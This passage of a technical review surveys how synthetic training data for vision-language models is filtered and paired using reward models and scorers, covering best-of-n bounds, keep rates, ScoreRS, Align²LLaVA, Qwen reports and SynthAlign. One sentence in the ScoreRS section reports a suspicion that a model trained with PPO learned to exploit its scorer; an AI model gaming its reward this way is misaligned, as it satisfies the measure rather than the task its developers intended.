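For *n* = 4, this is 1.39 − 0.75, or 0.64. Keeping the top 25% of the pool leaves the same number of answers, but the distance is 1.39 and the gain is 1.27.

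*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula for best-of-*n* is an upper bound on the distance, although it is often quoted as exact. The bound is close to exact only when the generator rarely writes the same answer twice. If a model says "yes" or "no" with equal probability, the distance can never exceed ln 2, or 0.69, but the formula gives 1.84 for *n* = 16. The paper also shows that the selected answer scores higher than a fresh one at most *n*/(*n* + 1) of the time. That limit is 80% for four candidates and 94% for sixteen, so most of the possible improvement comes from the first few candidates.

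Exponential weighting gives the highest mean score for a given distance, a result Beirami and colleagues start from. If scores are normally distributed, raising the mean by λ standard deviations this way requires a distance of λ²/2. A gain of 1.03 standard deviations requires a distance of 0.53 with exponential weighting, 0.64 with best-of-4, and about 1.0 when keeping roughly the top 37% of the data.

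This measure shows little about what has been lost, because it averages over the selected examples. Averaging over the original examples gives a different measure, for which *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) lists a best-of-*n* bound of *n* − 1 − ln *n*, or 1.61 for *n* = 4. If only a top share of the pool is kept, this second measure is infinite, because everything below the cut-off has probability zero. Best-of-*n* or weighting is therefore a better choice than a hard cut across the pool for a developer worried about losing rare kinds of answer.

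### Keep rate and length of training

The best keep rate also depends on how long training will last, because a model repeats each example more often when the set is small. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* tested this by training CLIP models on a pool of 128 million web pairs. When training covered 32 million examples, keeping the top 10–20% by CLIP score worked best and keeping the top 40% worked worst. At 640 million, the order reversed. When training covered 128 million examples, LAION's filter beat the unfiltered pool by 7.5 percentage points, averaged over 18 tasks. Beyond 450 million, it did worse than no filter, because by then the model had seen each remaining pair more than 30 times.

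In text-only pretraining, *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) also found that the best keep rate rises with compute, but how fast it rises depends on the data pool. Ten times as much compute raised the best rate by a factor of about 1.8 in one pool and 1.4 in another. At the largest compute budget considered, the predicted best rates were 30% and 10%.

Repetition doesn't fully explain why filtered sets lose their advantage in longer training. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) compared filtered and unfiltered sets of 5 billion pairs each. After a billion training examples, the model trained on the CLIP-filtered set had a zero-shot ImageNet error rate 3.5 points lower than the model trained on the unfiltered set. After 30 billion, the lead was 0.4 points. On CIFAR-100, another classification test, it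 went from 1.4 points ahead to 1.8 behind. Training repeated both sets equally often, so the unfiltered set may have gained ground because it contained more to learn.

These results concern web data and long pretraining runs. Supervised fine-tuning usually makes only a few passes over its data, and a developer who uses synthetic data can generate more examples instead of repeating the ones that passed the filter. At a keep rate of 10%, however, the developer has to generate a million examples to get a training set of 100,000.

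### Hard filtering against reward weighting

Chen, Hansen-Estruch and colleagues (2026) compared a threshold with soft weighting on the same synthetic data in *Unified Text-Image Generation with Weakness-Targeted Post-Training*. They used BAGEL, a unified model that writes out its reasoning and then produces an image. They had a language model work from hand-checked examples to write about 3,500 prompts of kinds that BAGEL often fails, such as requests for exact numbers of objects or text on signs. BAGEL then generated about 100 samples for each prompt, 357,300 in all. The reward for each sample was the probability that a vision-language model answers "yes" when asked whether the image matches the prompt.

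The hard filter kept the 204,181 samples (57.1%) with a reward of at least 0.5 and weighted them equally. Reward weighting kept all the samples and multiplied each sample's loss by *e*<sup>5*r*</sup>, where *r* is the normalised reward. The team also trained a model on all the samples without weights.

| Model | Objects and positions (GenEval) | Long prompts (DPG-Bench) | World knowledge (WISE) | Text in images (OneIG-Bench) | Variety (OneIG-Bench) |
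|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL before training | 0.78 | 84.01 | 0.70 | 0.020 | 0.209 |
| All samples, unweighted | 0.79 | 83.57 | 0.68 | 0.010 | 0.143 |
| Hard filter | 0.78 | 83.82 | 0.70 | 0.009 | 0.134 |
| Reward weighting | 0.83 | 84.37 | 0.72 | 0.189 | 0.141 |

Hard filtering did not improve on the original model in any of the first four columns, though it slightly raised two other OneIG-Bench scores, for matching the prompt and for reasoning. Weighting improved all four, and the text-rendering score rose ninefold from a very low level. Chen and colleagues attribute the gain to how training uses the reward rather than to filtering alone. At the least, discarding bad samples does not guarantee a better model, even when the scorer separates good from bad well.

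The comparison does not establish that soft rules are better in general, because the team tried only one, fairly lenient threshold. With an exponent of 5, a sample whose normalised reward is 0.2 higher counts 2.7 times as much, so the weighted run may have concentrated on the very best samples more than the filter did. Its advantage could then come from being stricter rather than softer, and checking this would require testing several thresholds. The team also did not try best-of-*n*, which would have represented easy and hard prompts equally.

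The choice of reward also mattered. When Chen and colleagues weighted the samples by the preference scorer ImageReward, the model did worse than the original on long prompts and world knowledge, so weighting did not make up for an unsuitable scorer. All four benchmarks test image generation, so the result may not carry over to models that answer questions about images.

Variety fell by about a third even without selection, from 0.209 to 0.143, and selection changed it little further. Most of the loss in this experiment came from training the model on its own output, and this loss can compound over repeated rounds.

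### Quality against variety

High-scoring examples often resemble one another, so a strict cutoff can make a training set less varied while raising its average quality. Research on this trade-off mostly uses scores for difficulty, text quality or image-text match rather than human preference, so it is better evidence about selection rules than about preference scorers.

The cleanest experiment used only text. For *SPARQ*, Havrilla, Hughes and colleagues (2025) had a model write 300,000 mathematics problems and measured quality by difficulty, meaning how often a smaller model failed to solve each one. They removed problems that the smaller model almost always or almost never solved. They then drew equal-sized subsets from the rest, selecting for difficulty, for variety of mathematical skills, for both, or at random.

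Selecting for difficulty helped more on MATH, a test similar to the problems that seeded the data, while selecting for variety helped more on AIME, a harder competition. With 96 attempts at each AIME problem, the model trained on the varied subset solved 25%, compared with 19% for the model trained on a random subset, but its advantage became clear only from about 16 attempts. Selecting for both difficulty and variety worked best at nearly every dataset size. With about 32,000 examples, it reached 45.5% on MATH, close to the 47% of a model trained on 500,000. The harder problems were also more likely to contain errors, so even here the quality score ranked some bad data highly.

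For vision-language models, keeping only the top-scoring examples often works worse than keeping a random sample of the same size. *DOSE* (Wu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) kept 20% of a standard set of 665,000 training examples for LLaVA-1.5. A random 20% preserved 94.5% of the full set's performance, while the top 20% by CLIP score preserved 91.2%. The paper's own method draws examples at random twice, once by text quality and once by CLIP similarity, with odds that rise exponentially with the score. It keeps the examples drawn both times, and these preserved 96.0% of the performance.

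Weighted draws also beat the top share when Wu and colleagues used one score at a time, but they didn't always beat the random subset. Draws weighted by perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is, still scored slightly below the random subset on two of three tests. The size of the benefit is also uncertain because the paper gives two different results, 51.4 and 57.1, for the CLIP top share on the same test.

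*MLLM-Selector* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) scored examples by how well a partly trained model predicts the given answer. Ma and colleagues sorted the examples by score into bands of 50,000 examples and drew equally from each band, favouring higher scores within it. This averaged 61.5 over six benchmarks. Choosing the highest-scoring examples and choosing the lowest-scoring ones both averaged 60.5, and choosing at random averaged 60.4, so the score alone hardly identified useful examples. Bands of 1,000, which Ma and colleagues describe as close to random selection, still averaged 61.3. Much of the gain may therefore come from their two-stage training rather than from the choice of data.

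*DICS* (2026) found that selecting for variety added a little to a good quality score but could not replace it. With 25% of the data, the top-scoring examples reached 100.4% of full-data performance, the score combined with farthest point selection reached 101.4%, and variety alone reached 97.0%. A compromise that takes less compute is to fill half the set with top-scoring examples and half with random ones. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) tested this on text-only models and found the mixture better in three of five instruction-tuning setups and top-scoring examples alone better in the other two.

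Mild filtering is less risky than aggressive filtering. Lee and Hwang kept the 70% of examples that depended most on the image, and training on them gave better results on most measures than training on a random 70%. On one benchmark, 63.5% of answers contained hallucinations, compared with 71.3% for the random subset. Wiedmann and colleagues likewise report that keeping a broad range of data worked better for FineVision than filtering aggressively.

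The highest-scoring examples may not be the most useful. Sun and colleagues got their best results with examples that their evaluating model judged correct by only a small margin. Training on 15% of the data chosen this way beat training on the full dataset by 4.8%, whereas training on the top-scoring examples did worse than training on a random selection. Before settling on a strict cutoff, a developer should train small models on the data kept by a mild cutoff, a strict cutoff and a middle band of scores, using the same number of training steps for each.

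## Filtering questions and answers for supervised fine-tuning

Either the question or the answer in a synthetic example can be faulty. A question about a dog's breed cannot be answered from a photograph in which the dog is too blurred to identify, and a sensible question can still get a false answer. In *Align²LLaVA*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) therefore trained one scorer for questions and another for answers, and filtered a synthetic dataset with each in turn. They also rewrote the remaining examples, which makes it harder to tell how much the filtering itself helped.

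### Separate scorers for questions and answers

The team started with 960 images from LLaVA-Instruct, a dataset written by GPT-4. Each image came with a detailed description, a reasoning question, or a multi-turn conversation. GPT-4V, which could see the image, and a text-only GPT-4, which worked from captions and object positions, each wrote up to three alternatives. Including the original, each image had four to seven candidates to rank. The team ended up with 960 sets of answers but only 800 sets of questions, because the requests for descriptions came from a fixed list.

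Seven computer science students did the ranking, with one student ranking each set and two or three others reviewing it. This catches mistakes but doesn't measure how often people agree when they rank independently. The guidelines penalised questions that could be answered without the image, gave away what it shows, or couldn't be answered from it. Answers had to be accurate and relevant, and include as much useful detail from the image as possible. These criteria favour longer answers, as do those in *Filter & Align*.

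Both scorers are copies of LLaVA-1.5-7B fitted with a score head. On held-out sets, the question scorer agreed with the students on 60.6% of pairs and the answer scorer on 65.1%. CLIP similarity agreed on 44.6% and 51.5%, no better than guessing. Huang and colleagues looked at some of the errors and found that the two candidates were often about equally good, so picking the wrong one does little harm. The scorers are still weak, since 60.6% corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.33 under the assumptions of the previous section.

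The data to be filtered also came from a different model. CogVLM-17B wrote a question and three answers for each of 158,000 images, whereas the students had ranked text by GPT-4 and GPT-4V. The filtering then took four steps:

1. The question scorer ranks all the questions, and the top 30% stay.
2. The answer scorer picks the best of the three answers to each remaining question.
3. The answer scorer ranks the chosen answers against each other, and the top 30% stay. Descriptions skip the first step, so only their top 9% stay here.
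4. A language model rewrites what is left, about 14,000 examples.

For conversations, the question scorer evaluates all the questions together, because they should not repeat each other, but the answer scorer picks the best answer for each turn separately. The generating model bases each later answer on its own earlier ones, so picking turn by turn can combine answers from conversations that contradict each other. In one of the paper's examples, about a plate of crab cakes, three of the chosen answers come from one candidate conversation and one comes from the other. The two candidates disagree on whether there are two or three dollops of sauce and on which side of the plate the knife lies.

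### Rewriting the surviving examples

The rewriting model is the language model inside LLaVA-1.5, the model to be trained on the data. Huang and colleagues argue that training on text in an unfamiliar style forces a model to change how it writes, which can damage what it already knows. They had the language model rewrite each question and answer in its own style without changing the meaning. The model then compared the two versions, and the team kept the original wherever the model found a problem with the rewrite.

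The language model can't check either version against the image because it has no access to it, and no scorer rates the result. In one of the paper's examples, the chosen answer describes the object in a person's hand as not clearly visible and possibly an educational tool. The other two candidates call it a handbag. The rewritten answer omits that the object is hard to see and says that it appears to be an exhibit or an educational tool. In another example, the rewrite changes a bus heading towards Liverpool Street to one heading towards Liverpool Street station.

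### How the filtered data compared with the full set

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on the 14,000 examples and, for comparison, on all 158,000. Both models also trained on the unfiltered captions and short questions from LLaVA-1.5's usual training data, so discarding 91% of the synthetic examples shortened training of the 7-billion-parameter model only from 7 hours to 5.5.

| Benchmark | 7B, all 158,000 | 7B, 14,000 kept | 13B, all 158,000 | 13B, 14,000 kept |
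|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 75.8 | 75.9 | 77.4 | 77.4 |
| VizWiz | 47.1 | 45.6 | 53.9 | 51.5 |
| ScienceQA | 66.1 | 66.8 | 69.5 | 70.0 |
| TextVQA | 54.6 | 55.1 | 58.8 | 58.8 |
| MME | 1396.9 | 1448.0 | 1471.1 | 1495.9 |
| MMBench | 62.2 | 61.1 | 63.8 | 64.0 |
| LLaVA-Bench | 43.2 | 50.2 | 43.6 | 53.0 |
| MM-Vet | 27.3 | 28.1 | 29.6 | 31.3 |

Most differences are small, except on LLaVA-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers to 60 open-ended questions. Style and thoroughness therefore count for more there than on tests with one-word answers. On POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if particular objects are in an image, accuracy rose by 0.4 to 0.5 points, so the smaller training set did not increase object hallucination. Human evaluators also preferred the answers from the model trained on filtered data.

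Scores on VizWiz, which uses photographs and questions from blind people, fell at both model sizes. The likely cause is the loss of data rather than the choice of examples, because a 7B model trained on 14,000 random examples scored even lower, at 44.5. In *DICS*, training on a random quarter of LLaVA-1.5's data also lowered the VizWiz score, from 31.8 to 29.5.

### How much the filter contributed

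The comparison with the full set combines the effects of using less data, choosing it better and rewriting it. The team's other experiments with the 7B model help to separate these effects.

| Synthetic training data | ScienceQA | MME | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 158,000 | 66.1 | 1396.9 | 43.2 |
| Random 14,000 | 66.5 | 1405.3 | 41.6 |
| Filtered 14,000 | 66.3 | 1431.3 | 42.9 |
| Filtered and rewritten, without the review | 67.4 | 1408.8 | 49.0 |
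| Filtered, rewritten and reviewed | 66.8 | 1448.0 | 50.2 |

On LLaVA-Bench, the full procedure beat the random subset by 8.6 points. The filter alone gained 1.3 points, which left it below the full dataset, and the other 7.3 required the rewrite and its review. On MME, a broad test of perception with yes-or-no questions, the filter accounted for a larger share of the gain, about 26 of the 43 points, but rewriting without the review erased most of that gain. On ScienceQA, the filtered subset scored slightly below the random one.

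This division assumes that the random subset kept its original wording, and Huang and colleagues don't say whether it did. If they rewrote it too, filtering accounts for all 8.6 points, and rewriting helps only when the examples are well chosen. That seems less likely, but another of their results doesn't rule it out. They report using CLIP scores instead of their own scorers in the same curation pipeline, and the resulting model reached only 40.4 on LLaVA-Bench and 1389.4 on MME. If that pipeline included the rewrite, rewriting brought no visible benefit for the examples CLIP chose.

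A comparison with a rewritten random subset, clearly labelled as such, would show whether the preference scorers were responsible for the results. Training each model several times would also help, because the paper gives one score per model and a difference of 1.3 points on 60 questions could easily be chance. For now, the paper is good evidence that a small, carefully prepared set can replace a large synthetic one on most of these tests, but much weaker evidence that the preference scorers were the reason.

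### A scorer for satellite and aerial images

General-purpose models are less reliable on images taken from above than on ordinary photographs, so the training data they generate for these images contain many errors. Some of the questions cannot be answered from the image. *Quality-Driven Curation of Remote Sensing Vision-Language Data via Learned Scoring Models* (Muhtar, Zhang and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) introduces a scorer called ScoreRS to filter such data. Models supplied nearly all of the scorer's training labels.

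The largest group of comparisons, about 72,000, concerns captions. Three vision-language models described each image, and GPT-4o rated the descriptions for accuracy, completeness, conciseness, objectivity and spatial clarity. The description with the highest average rating became the better example, and the other two became the worse ones. Rating conciseness is useful because it gives the scorer some reason not to favour longer descriptions.

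Another 26,000 comparisons come from existing question-answer datasets. For questions with a definite answer, the team paired that answer with a wrong one from Qwen2-VL-7B, a small open model. For open-ended questions, the larger Qwen2-VL-72B compared the dataset's answer with two new ones. Muhtar and colleagues did not assume the dataset's answer was the best, because older models had written many of the dataset answers, which were often too short or wrong. The last 33,000 comparisons cover specialist questions on subjects such as farming and disaster damage, for which the team wrote templates by hand.

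Human experts agreed with GPT-4o on 926 of 1,000 caption pairs, but this check did not cover the answers. ScoreRS picked the preferred text in 93.0% of 6,000 held-out pairs. It learned first from text-only comparisons, then from captions, and finally from questions and answers. Training on all the image data at once, after the text stage, gave only 82.1%. Since the held-out labels come from the same sources as the training labels, the 93.0% mostly measures how well ScoreRS imitates its judges. That figure is not comparable with the 60.6% and 65.1% that Huang and colleagues measured against people's rankings.

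To test the filter, the team fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B in two stages, first on captions written by Gemini Flash and then on questions and answers taken mostly from standard benchmark datasets. They ranked the data with either ScoreRS or LongCLIP, a version of CLIP that accepts longer texts.

| Captions kept | Questions and answers kept | Ranked by | Classification | Question answering | Locating objects | LHRS-Bench |
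|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | All | – | 79.15 | 74.45 | 53.28 | 65.23 |
| 30% | All | LongCLIP | 77.30 | 75.21 | 54.60 | 65.50 |
| 30% | All | ScoreRS | 80.05 | 77.16 | 55.22 | 66.24 |
| 30% | 30% | LongCLIP | 74.10 | 74.15 | 50.27 | 64.79 |
| 30% | 30% | ScoreRS | 77.57 | 78.25 | 54.22 | 66.24 |
| 30% | 60% | LongCLIP | 79.49 | 81.98 | 53.01 | 66.03 |
| 30% | 60% | ScoreRS | 83.23 | 82.84 | 55.58 | 66.58 |

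ScoreRS beat LongCLIP on every average at every keep rate. The paper's main claim, that the top 30% beats the full data, holds for the captions. Keeping only 30% of the questions and answers as well pushed classification below the full-data result, while keeping 60% gave the best results in the table. Muhtar and colleagues attribute this to the source of the data, saying that synthetic captions contain a lot worth discarding and benchmark datasets contain less.

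It's less clear how much of the improvement depends on ScoreRS. Filtering the questions and answers to 60% with LongCLIP raised the average question-answering score from 75.21 to 81.98, almost as high as with ScoreRS. Roughly two thirds of that rise came from one of the five tests averaged, which measures whether the model can tell if something is present in a low-resolution image. The score on that test rose from 69.43 to 92.67. Removing data may have helped on this test by changing the mix of questions or the way the model answers them. The experiment didn't include a random 60%, which would have shown whether the choice of examples mattered.

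A filter that beats CLIP still needs to be compared with random selection, because CLIP does not consistently beat random selection itself. With a quarter of LLaVA-1.5's data, *DICS* reports 98.7% of full-data performance for examples chosen by CLIP and 96.7% for examples chosen at random. But CLIP did worse than random selection when Wu and colleagues kept a fifth of the same dataset, and also in experiments by Huang and colleagues. *DICS* tested other simple scores too, and selecting by length retained only about 89% of full-data performance, while selecting by perplexity retained about 90%.

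Muhtar and colleagues also used ScoreRS to select captions for fine-tuning CLIP. The benefit was clearest on Skyscript, a dataset whose captions come from rules applied to map data. Training on all of it lowered average classification accuracy from 57.6% to 45.9%. Training on the 30% that CLIP rated highest gave 55.6%, and only the 30% chosen by ScoreRS improved on the original model, at 59.6%.

The same scorer was less successful in reinforcement learning. When the team used its raw scores as the reward in PPO, classification fell from 84.6 to 81.6 and question answering from 86.5 to 84.7. The team suspects that the settings were poor or that the model had learned to exploit the scorer. Using a different algorithm and rewarding only answers that outscored a reference answer worked better. Filtering by rank avoids part of this problem because it uses only the order of the scores.

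### Filtering by image and by instruction

Some filtering methods assess the image before the text. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Picking the Cream of the Crop*, started with 175,000 random examples from the LLaVA-OneVision dataset and first removed those with uninformative images, such as a nearly empty presentation slide. They counted the separate regions and the kinds of object in each image, then had several vision-language models rate its content on aspects such as events, emotions and composition. These ratings tended to be either very high or very low, so they were of little use for ranking the images in between.

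The instruction filter, which came last, measured how predictable the answer's opening words were and how much the image helped a model predict the text, which is close to Lee and Hwang's test. None of these measures was trained on human preferences.

The team then removed the filters one after another and retrained Qwen2-VL. The averages below cover seven benchmarks.

| Filters applied | Examples | 2B model | 7B model |
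|---|---|---|---|
| All | 80,000 | 61.0 | 68.2 |
| Without the instruction filter | 100,000 | 57.8 | 65.9 |
| Also without the models' image ratings | 115,000 | 57.2 | 65.3 |
| None | 175,000 | 55.5 | 63.2 |

The instruction filter removed 20,000 examples and raised the average by 3.2 points for the smaller model and 2.3 for the larger. Filtering by region and object counts removed 60,000 and raised the average by 1.6 and 2.1 points, respectively. Using the models' ratings of the images added only about half a point. This suggests that a developer with limited resources should first check whether the question and answer depend on the image.

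These figures depend on the order of the filters, though. The instruction filter worked only on images that had passed the others, and it might have gained more or less on the unfiltered set. Liu and colleagues also didn't train on a random subset of 80,000. Unusually, all their larger sets gave worse results, possibly because longer fine-tuning on this kind of data harms a model that has already had extensive training. If so, a random subset of that size would have produced some of the same gain.

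### What developers disclose

Developers of leading open models also filter generated answers with reward models, but they publish little about the results. The best-documented examples come from Alibaba's Qwen family. In the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), a classifier first sorts the supervised fine-tuning questions and answers into eight domains and 30 subcategories, so that each kind of data can have its own filtering rules. This avoids part of the problem with using a single cut-off across tasks. Simple rules then remove truncated, repetitive or harmful entries, and reward models trained on the Qwen2.5-VL series score the rest.

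These reward models rate questions for difficulty and relevance, and answers for correctness, completeness, clarity, relevance and helpfulness. For questions about images, they also check whether the answer uses the visual information correctly. The final set has about 2 million entries, half of them text only.

For reasoning tasks, the developers added rejection sampling. They had an intermediate version of the model answer questions with known solutions and kept only the answers that matched. This check doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, but the model can reach a correct answer through reasoning that ignores or misreads the image. The developers also filtered the intermediate steps, and they acknowledge that getting the model to integrate image and text properly remains difficult.

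The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (November 2025) describes a similar procedure for about 1.2 million examples, a third of them text only. Qwen2.5-VL first discards questions whose answers are hard to verify and clarifies ambiguous ones. Reward models derived from Qwen2.5-VL then score the answers on much the same criteria as before, and also catch faults that simple rules miss, such as a sudden change of style. Discarding hard-to-verify questions makes the answers easier to trust, but it probably also removes many of the open-ended questions on which people's preferences matter most.

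For mathematics problems with images, the developers added a check that needs no reward model. To remove questions that don't need the image, they gave the text of each problem to a text-only model and threw out the ones it solved.

In describing the filtering, neither report gives the reward models' accuracy, the cut-offs or the share of examples removed. Neither compares a model trained on the filtered data with one trained on unfiltered data or on a random subset. Comparing successive Qwen models does not reveal the effect of the filtering either. The fine-tuning set shrank from 2 million examples to 1.2 million between the two reports, but the later training procedure also replaced DPO with distillation from a stronger model and reinforcement learning. Muhtar and colleagues name Llama 3.2 Vision and DeepSeek-VL2 as other models whose developers used scoring models to filter data, so the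 practice is common.

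## Building preference pairs from high- and low-scored answers

When a scorer has ranked several answers to one question, the developer can combine the highest-scored and lowest-scored answers into a preference pair, and DPO trains the model to favour the first over the second. The scorer's mistakes do more harm here than in supervised fine-tuning, because a mislabelled pair trains the model away from the better answer instead of just giving it a weaker example to copy.

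Pairing the highest-scored answer with the lowest-scored one makes labelling mistakes rarer. If scores and human judgement follow normal distributions, a scorer that agrees with people on two thirds of random pairs agrees on about 79% of pairs made from the highest- and lowest-scored of four answers. A scorer that agrees on only 60% of random pairs agrees on about 68% of these pairs, so nearly a third of the training pairs would still favour the answer people consider worse.

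### How SynthAlign makes its pairs

Wijaya, Nguyen and Cheung (2024), in *Multimodal Preference Data Synthetic Alignment with Reward Model*, built preference pairs without real photographs or new human labels. Their method, SynthAlign, first appeared in December 2024 under the name PDS-DPO. It has six steps:

1. GPT-4 writes prompts for an image generator on ten topics, such as art, school, transport and weather.
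2. The image generator Stable Diffusion makes four images for each prompt, each at a different guidance scale, a setting that controls how strictly it follows the prompt.
3. ImageReward scores the four images, and the highest-scoring one stays.
4. GPT-4 turns the original prompt into a question about the image.
5. Four versions of the vision-language model LLaVA-1.6 each answer the question.
6. ArmoRM, a reward model for text, scores the answers. The highest-scoring answer becomes the preferred one and the lowest-scoring answer the rejected one.

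For a prompt about an elderly couple feeding ducks, ImageReward gave 2.23 to the image made at a guidance scale of 7 and −0.18 to the image made at 9, in which the couple seem to be standing in the water. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this gap of 2.41 means about 92% of people would prefer the first image. For a metro train crossing a bridge, two of the images scored 2.15 and 2.08, so the formula gives nearly even odds. A wrong choice between them would do little harm, since both fit the prompt.

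The fourth step is riskier because GPT-4 takes the question's details from the prompt. The question about the train mentions "city skyscrapers visible in the distance". If Stable Diffusion left the skyscrapers out, the question would describe something that isn't there, and a model that accepted that description would hallucinate. *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) addresses this kind of hallucination. In one of its example pairs, both answers accept a false assumption about cars, and the preferred one only adds slightly more relevant detail. Choosing the highest- and lowest-scored answers can't prevent this, because one answer always scores highest even when all four are wrong. As a remedy, the paper weights each pair in the DPO loss by how much the two answers differ in meaning.

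### A scorer that reads only text

ArmoRM does not take the image as input. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built it on the language model Llama-3 8B and trained it on text (*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*). The example code in ArmoRM's online documentation gives it only a written question and a written answer.

The model predicts 19 separate ratings. A small network then reads the question and decides how much each rating should count. The overall score is

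$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\,\big(r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbose}}\big),$$

where *r<sub>i</sub>* is a rating, *g<sub>i</sub>*(*x*) its weight for the question *x*, and *r*<sub>verbose</sub> the rating for wordiness. Wang, Xiong and colleagues found that most ratings rose with wordiness. They therefore set each λ<sub>i</sub> so that the corrected rating no longer correlated with wordiness on UltraFeedback, a set of text conversations. The correction may not hold for answers about images.

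Wijaya and colleagues name five of the ratings: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Without the image, ArmoRM can score correctness only by how plausible an answer is given the question.

The paper's main text and supplement describe the resulting pairs differently. In the main text, the preferred answers are concise and precise, while the rejected ones are repetitive or speculative. In the supplement, the preferred answers are descriptive and flow well, and the rejected ones are narrower "though factual". If many of the rejected answers are factual, the pairs train a model on style at least as much as on accuracy.

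A text-only scorer may still reduce hallucination indirectly. One rejected answer about the train mentions boats that may be on the water and any greenery nearby. Such guesses can be recognized from the text alone, and a model that learns to avoid them will probably invent fewer objects.

### Mixed results on LLaVA-1.5

Wijaya and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on 9,000 pairs. The table shows some of the results reported for the method.

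| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MMHal-Bench: answers with a hallucination (%) | 51.0 | 25.0 |
| Object HalBench: per-sentence hallucination rate (%) | 66.8 | 40.7 |
| Object HalBench: per-object hallucination rate (%) | 12.7 | 24.8 |
| AMBER: objects in the image that the description covers (%) | 51.6 | 49.7 |
| MM-Vet: combined skills | 31.1 | 34.1 |
| ScienceQA: science questions | 66.8 | 68.9 |
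| TextVQA: reading text in images | 58.2 | 56.9 |
| MME: perception | 1513.5 | 1479.1 |

The largest improvement is on MMHal-Bench, where GPT-4V compares each answer with one written by a person. The number of hallucinated answers fell from 49 to 24 out of 96. That drop is too large to be chance, but the trained model had only three fewer hallucinated answers than GPT-4V, whose rate was 28.1%. AMBER coverage fell because the model mentioned slightly fewer of the objects in the images, so part of the reduction in hallucination may come from saying less.

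The two Object HalBench results are hard to reconcile. The per-sentence rate is the share of texts that contain at least one invented object, and the per-object rate, CHAIR, is the share of mentioned objects that are invented. If every text mentions about the same number of objects, the share of objects in the faulty texts that were invented would be 19% before training (12.7 divided by 66.8) and 61% after. With only 2,000 training pairs, the rates were 47.3% and 35.9%, which would make the share 76%.

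A model that invents three quarters of the objects in its faulty descriptions should also do badly on other hallucination tests, but the SynthAlign model doesn't. The other models in the same comparison have per-object rates between 7.9% and 12.7%. The most likely explanation is that SynthAlign and the other models were tested with different procedures. If so, the rise in the per-object rate and the fall in the per-sentence rate are both weak evidence that the model got worse or better.

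### Fewer "yes" answers on POPE

The correct answer is "yes" for half of POPE's questions about whether an object is in an image. After training on SynthAlign's pairs, accuracy rose from 86.1% to 87.6%. Precision, the share of the model's "yes" answers that are correct, rose from 89.1% to 97.8%. With balanced questions, accuracy *A* and precision *P* also determine recall *R*, the share of the objects present that the model confirms:

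$$R = \frac{P\,(2A-1)}{2P-1}.$$

Before training, this gives 0.891 × 0.722 / 0.782, or about 82%. After training, it gives 0.978 × 0.752 / 0.956, or about 77%.

In 1,000 questions, 500 about objects that are present and 500 about objects that are absent, the original model would correctly confirm 411 present objects and wrongly confirm 50 absent ones. The trained model would confirm 385 present objects and 9 absent ones. It makes 41 fewer false confirmations but misses 26 more real objects, and its share of "yes" answers falls from 46% to 39%. Overall accuracy improves, but a blind user who asks whether there is a car in the street may care more about the misses.

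### How much the scorer contributed

SynthAlign's preferred and rejected answers both come from LLaVA-1.6 models, which are newer and sometimes larger than the LLaVA-1.5 model being trained, so LLaVA-1.5 could have learned from these answers even if ArmoRM had ranked them badly.

Wijaya and colleagues varied only the number of pairs in the training data. POPE scores fell from 85.9 without the method to 82.1 with 2,000 pairs, then rose to 87.6 with 9,000. This suggests that a small set can do harm and that more pairs help, but it doesn't show whether the ranking matters. Testing that would have required a control that used the same answers but picked the preferred one at random, and the paper reports none. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone would also have helped separate the benefit of good examples from the benefit of contrasting them with rejected ones.

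LLaVA-1.5 may have improved mainly because it learned from answers written by newer models. The LLaVA-1.6 results partly test this, since models from its own series wrote the answers and that advantage largely disappears. Both Object HalBench rates got worse with 9,000 pairs, which fits this explanation, but both improved with 12,000, which counts against it. Without repeated runs, it's hard to know whether the extra 3,000 pairs made the difference.

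### Length and style within pairs

A model trained with DPO can learn any consistent difference between preferred and rejected answers. If the preferred answer is usually longer, the model can reduce its loss by writing longer answers, whatever the image shows.

Superficial differences do not all have the same effect. *BA-DPO* (2026) reports on text-only models trained on human judgements that favoured longer answers and formatted answers by similar odds, roughly 2.7 to 1 each. DPO made the answers 96 tokens longer but hardly changed how often the model used formatting. Methods that correct for length did not reliably correct for formatting. One of them, at its published strength, cut answers to 138 tokens but raised the share with formatting to 70%, so the training pressure had moved from length to formatting.

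Style is an especially easy shortcut when one model writes the preferred answers and another writes the rejected ones. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) examined such pairs for text-only models. One pair of models gave answers of similar length, but a simple classifier could still tell them apart by features such as bold text and hash marks, and DPO on their answers gave poor results. SynthAlign is less exposed to this problem because each of its four models can write either the preferred or the rejected answer. But if one of them writes most of the preferred answers, a model trained on the pairs will still learn its style.

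The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a series of text models, describes some simple precautions. The developers sampled four answers from the model they were about to train and had a judge model score them, mostly from 1 to 10 for helpfulness. For the helpfulness data, they kept the highest- and lowest-scored answers only if the highest scored above 6 and beat the lowest by at least 2 points. They also dropped pairs if one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale* (2026), another text-only project, also required a minimum score gap and removed near-duplicate answers.

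A limit on the length ratio still allows the preferred answer to be 40% longer in every pair. A developer should therefore also count how often the preferred answer is longer, and drop pairs until it is longer in about half of them.

For images, *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026) replaced the learned scorer with a check against human captions. Janus-Pro-7B answered each question twice, with differently worded prompts. Each answer's score depended on how many of its objects, attributes and spatial relations also appeared in human captions of the photograph. Unlike ArmoRM's score, this one depends on what is in the picture. But it works only for images that people have already captioned, and longer answers have more chances to match.

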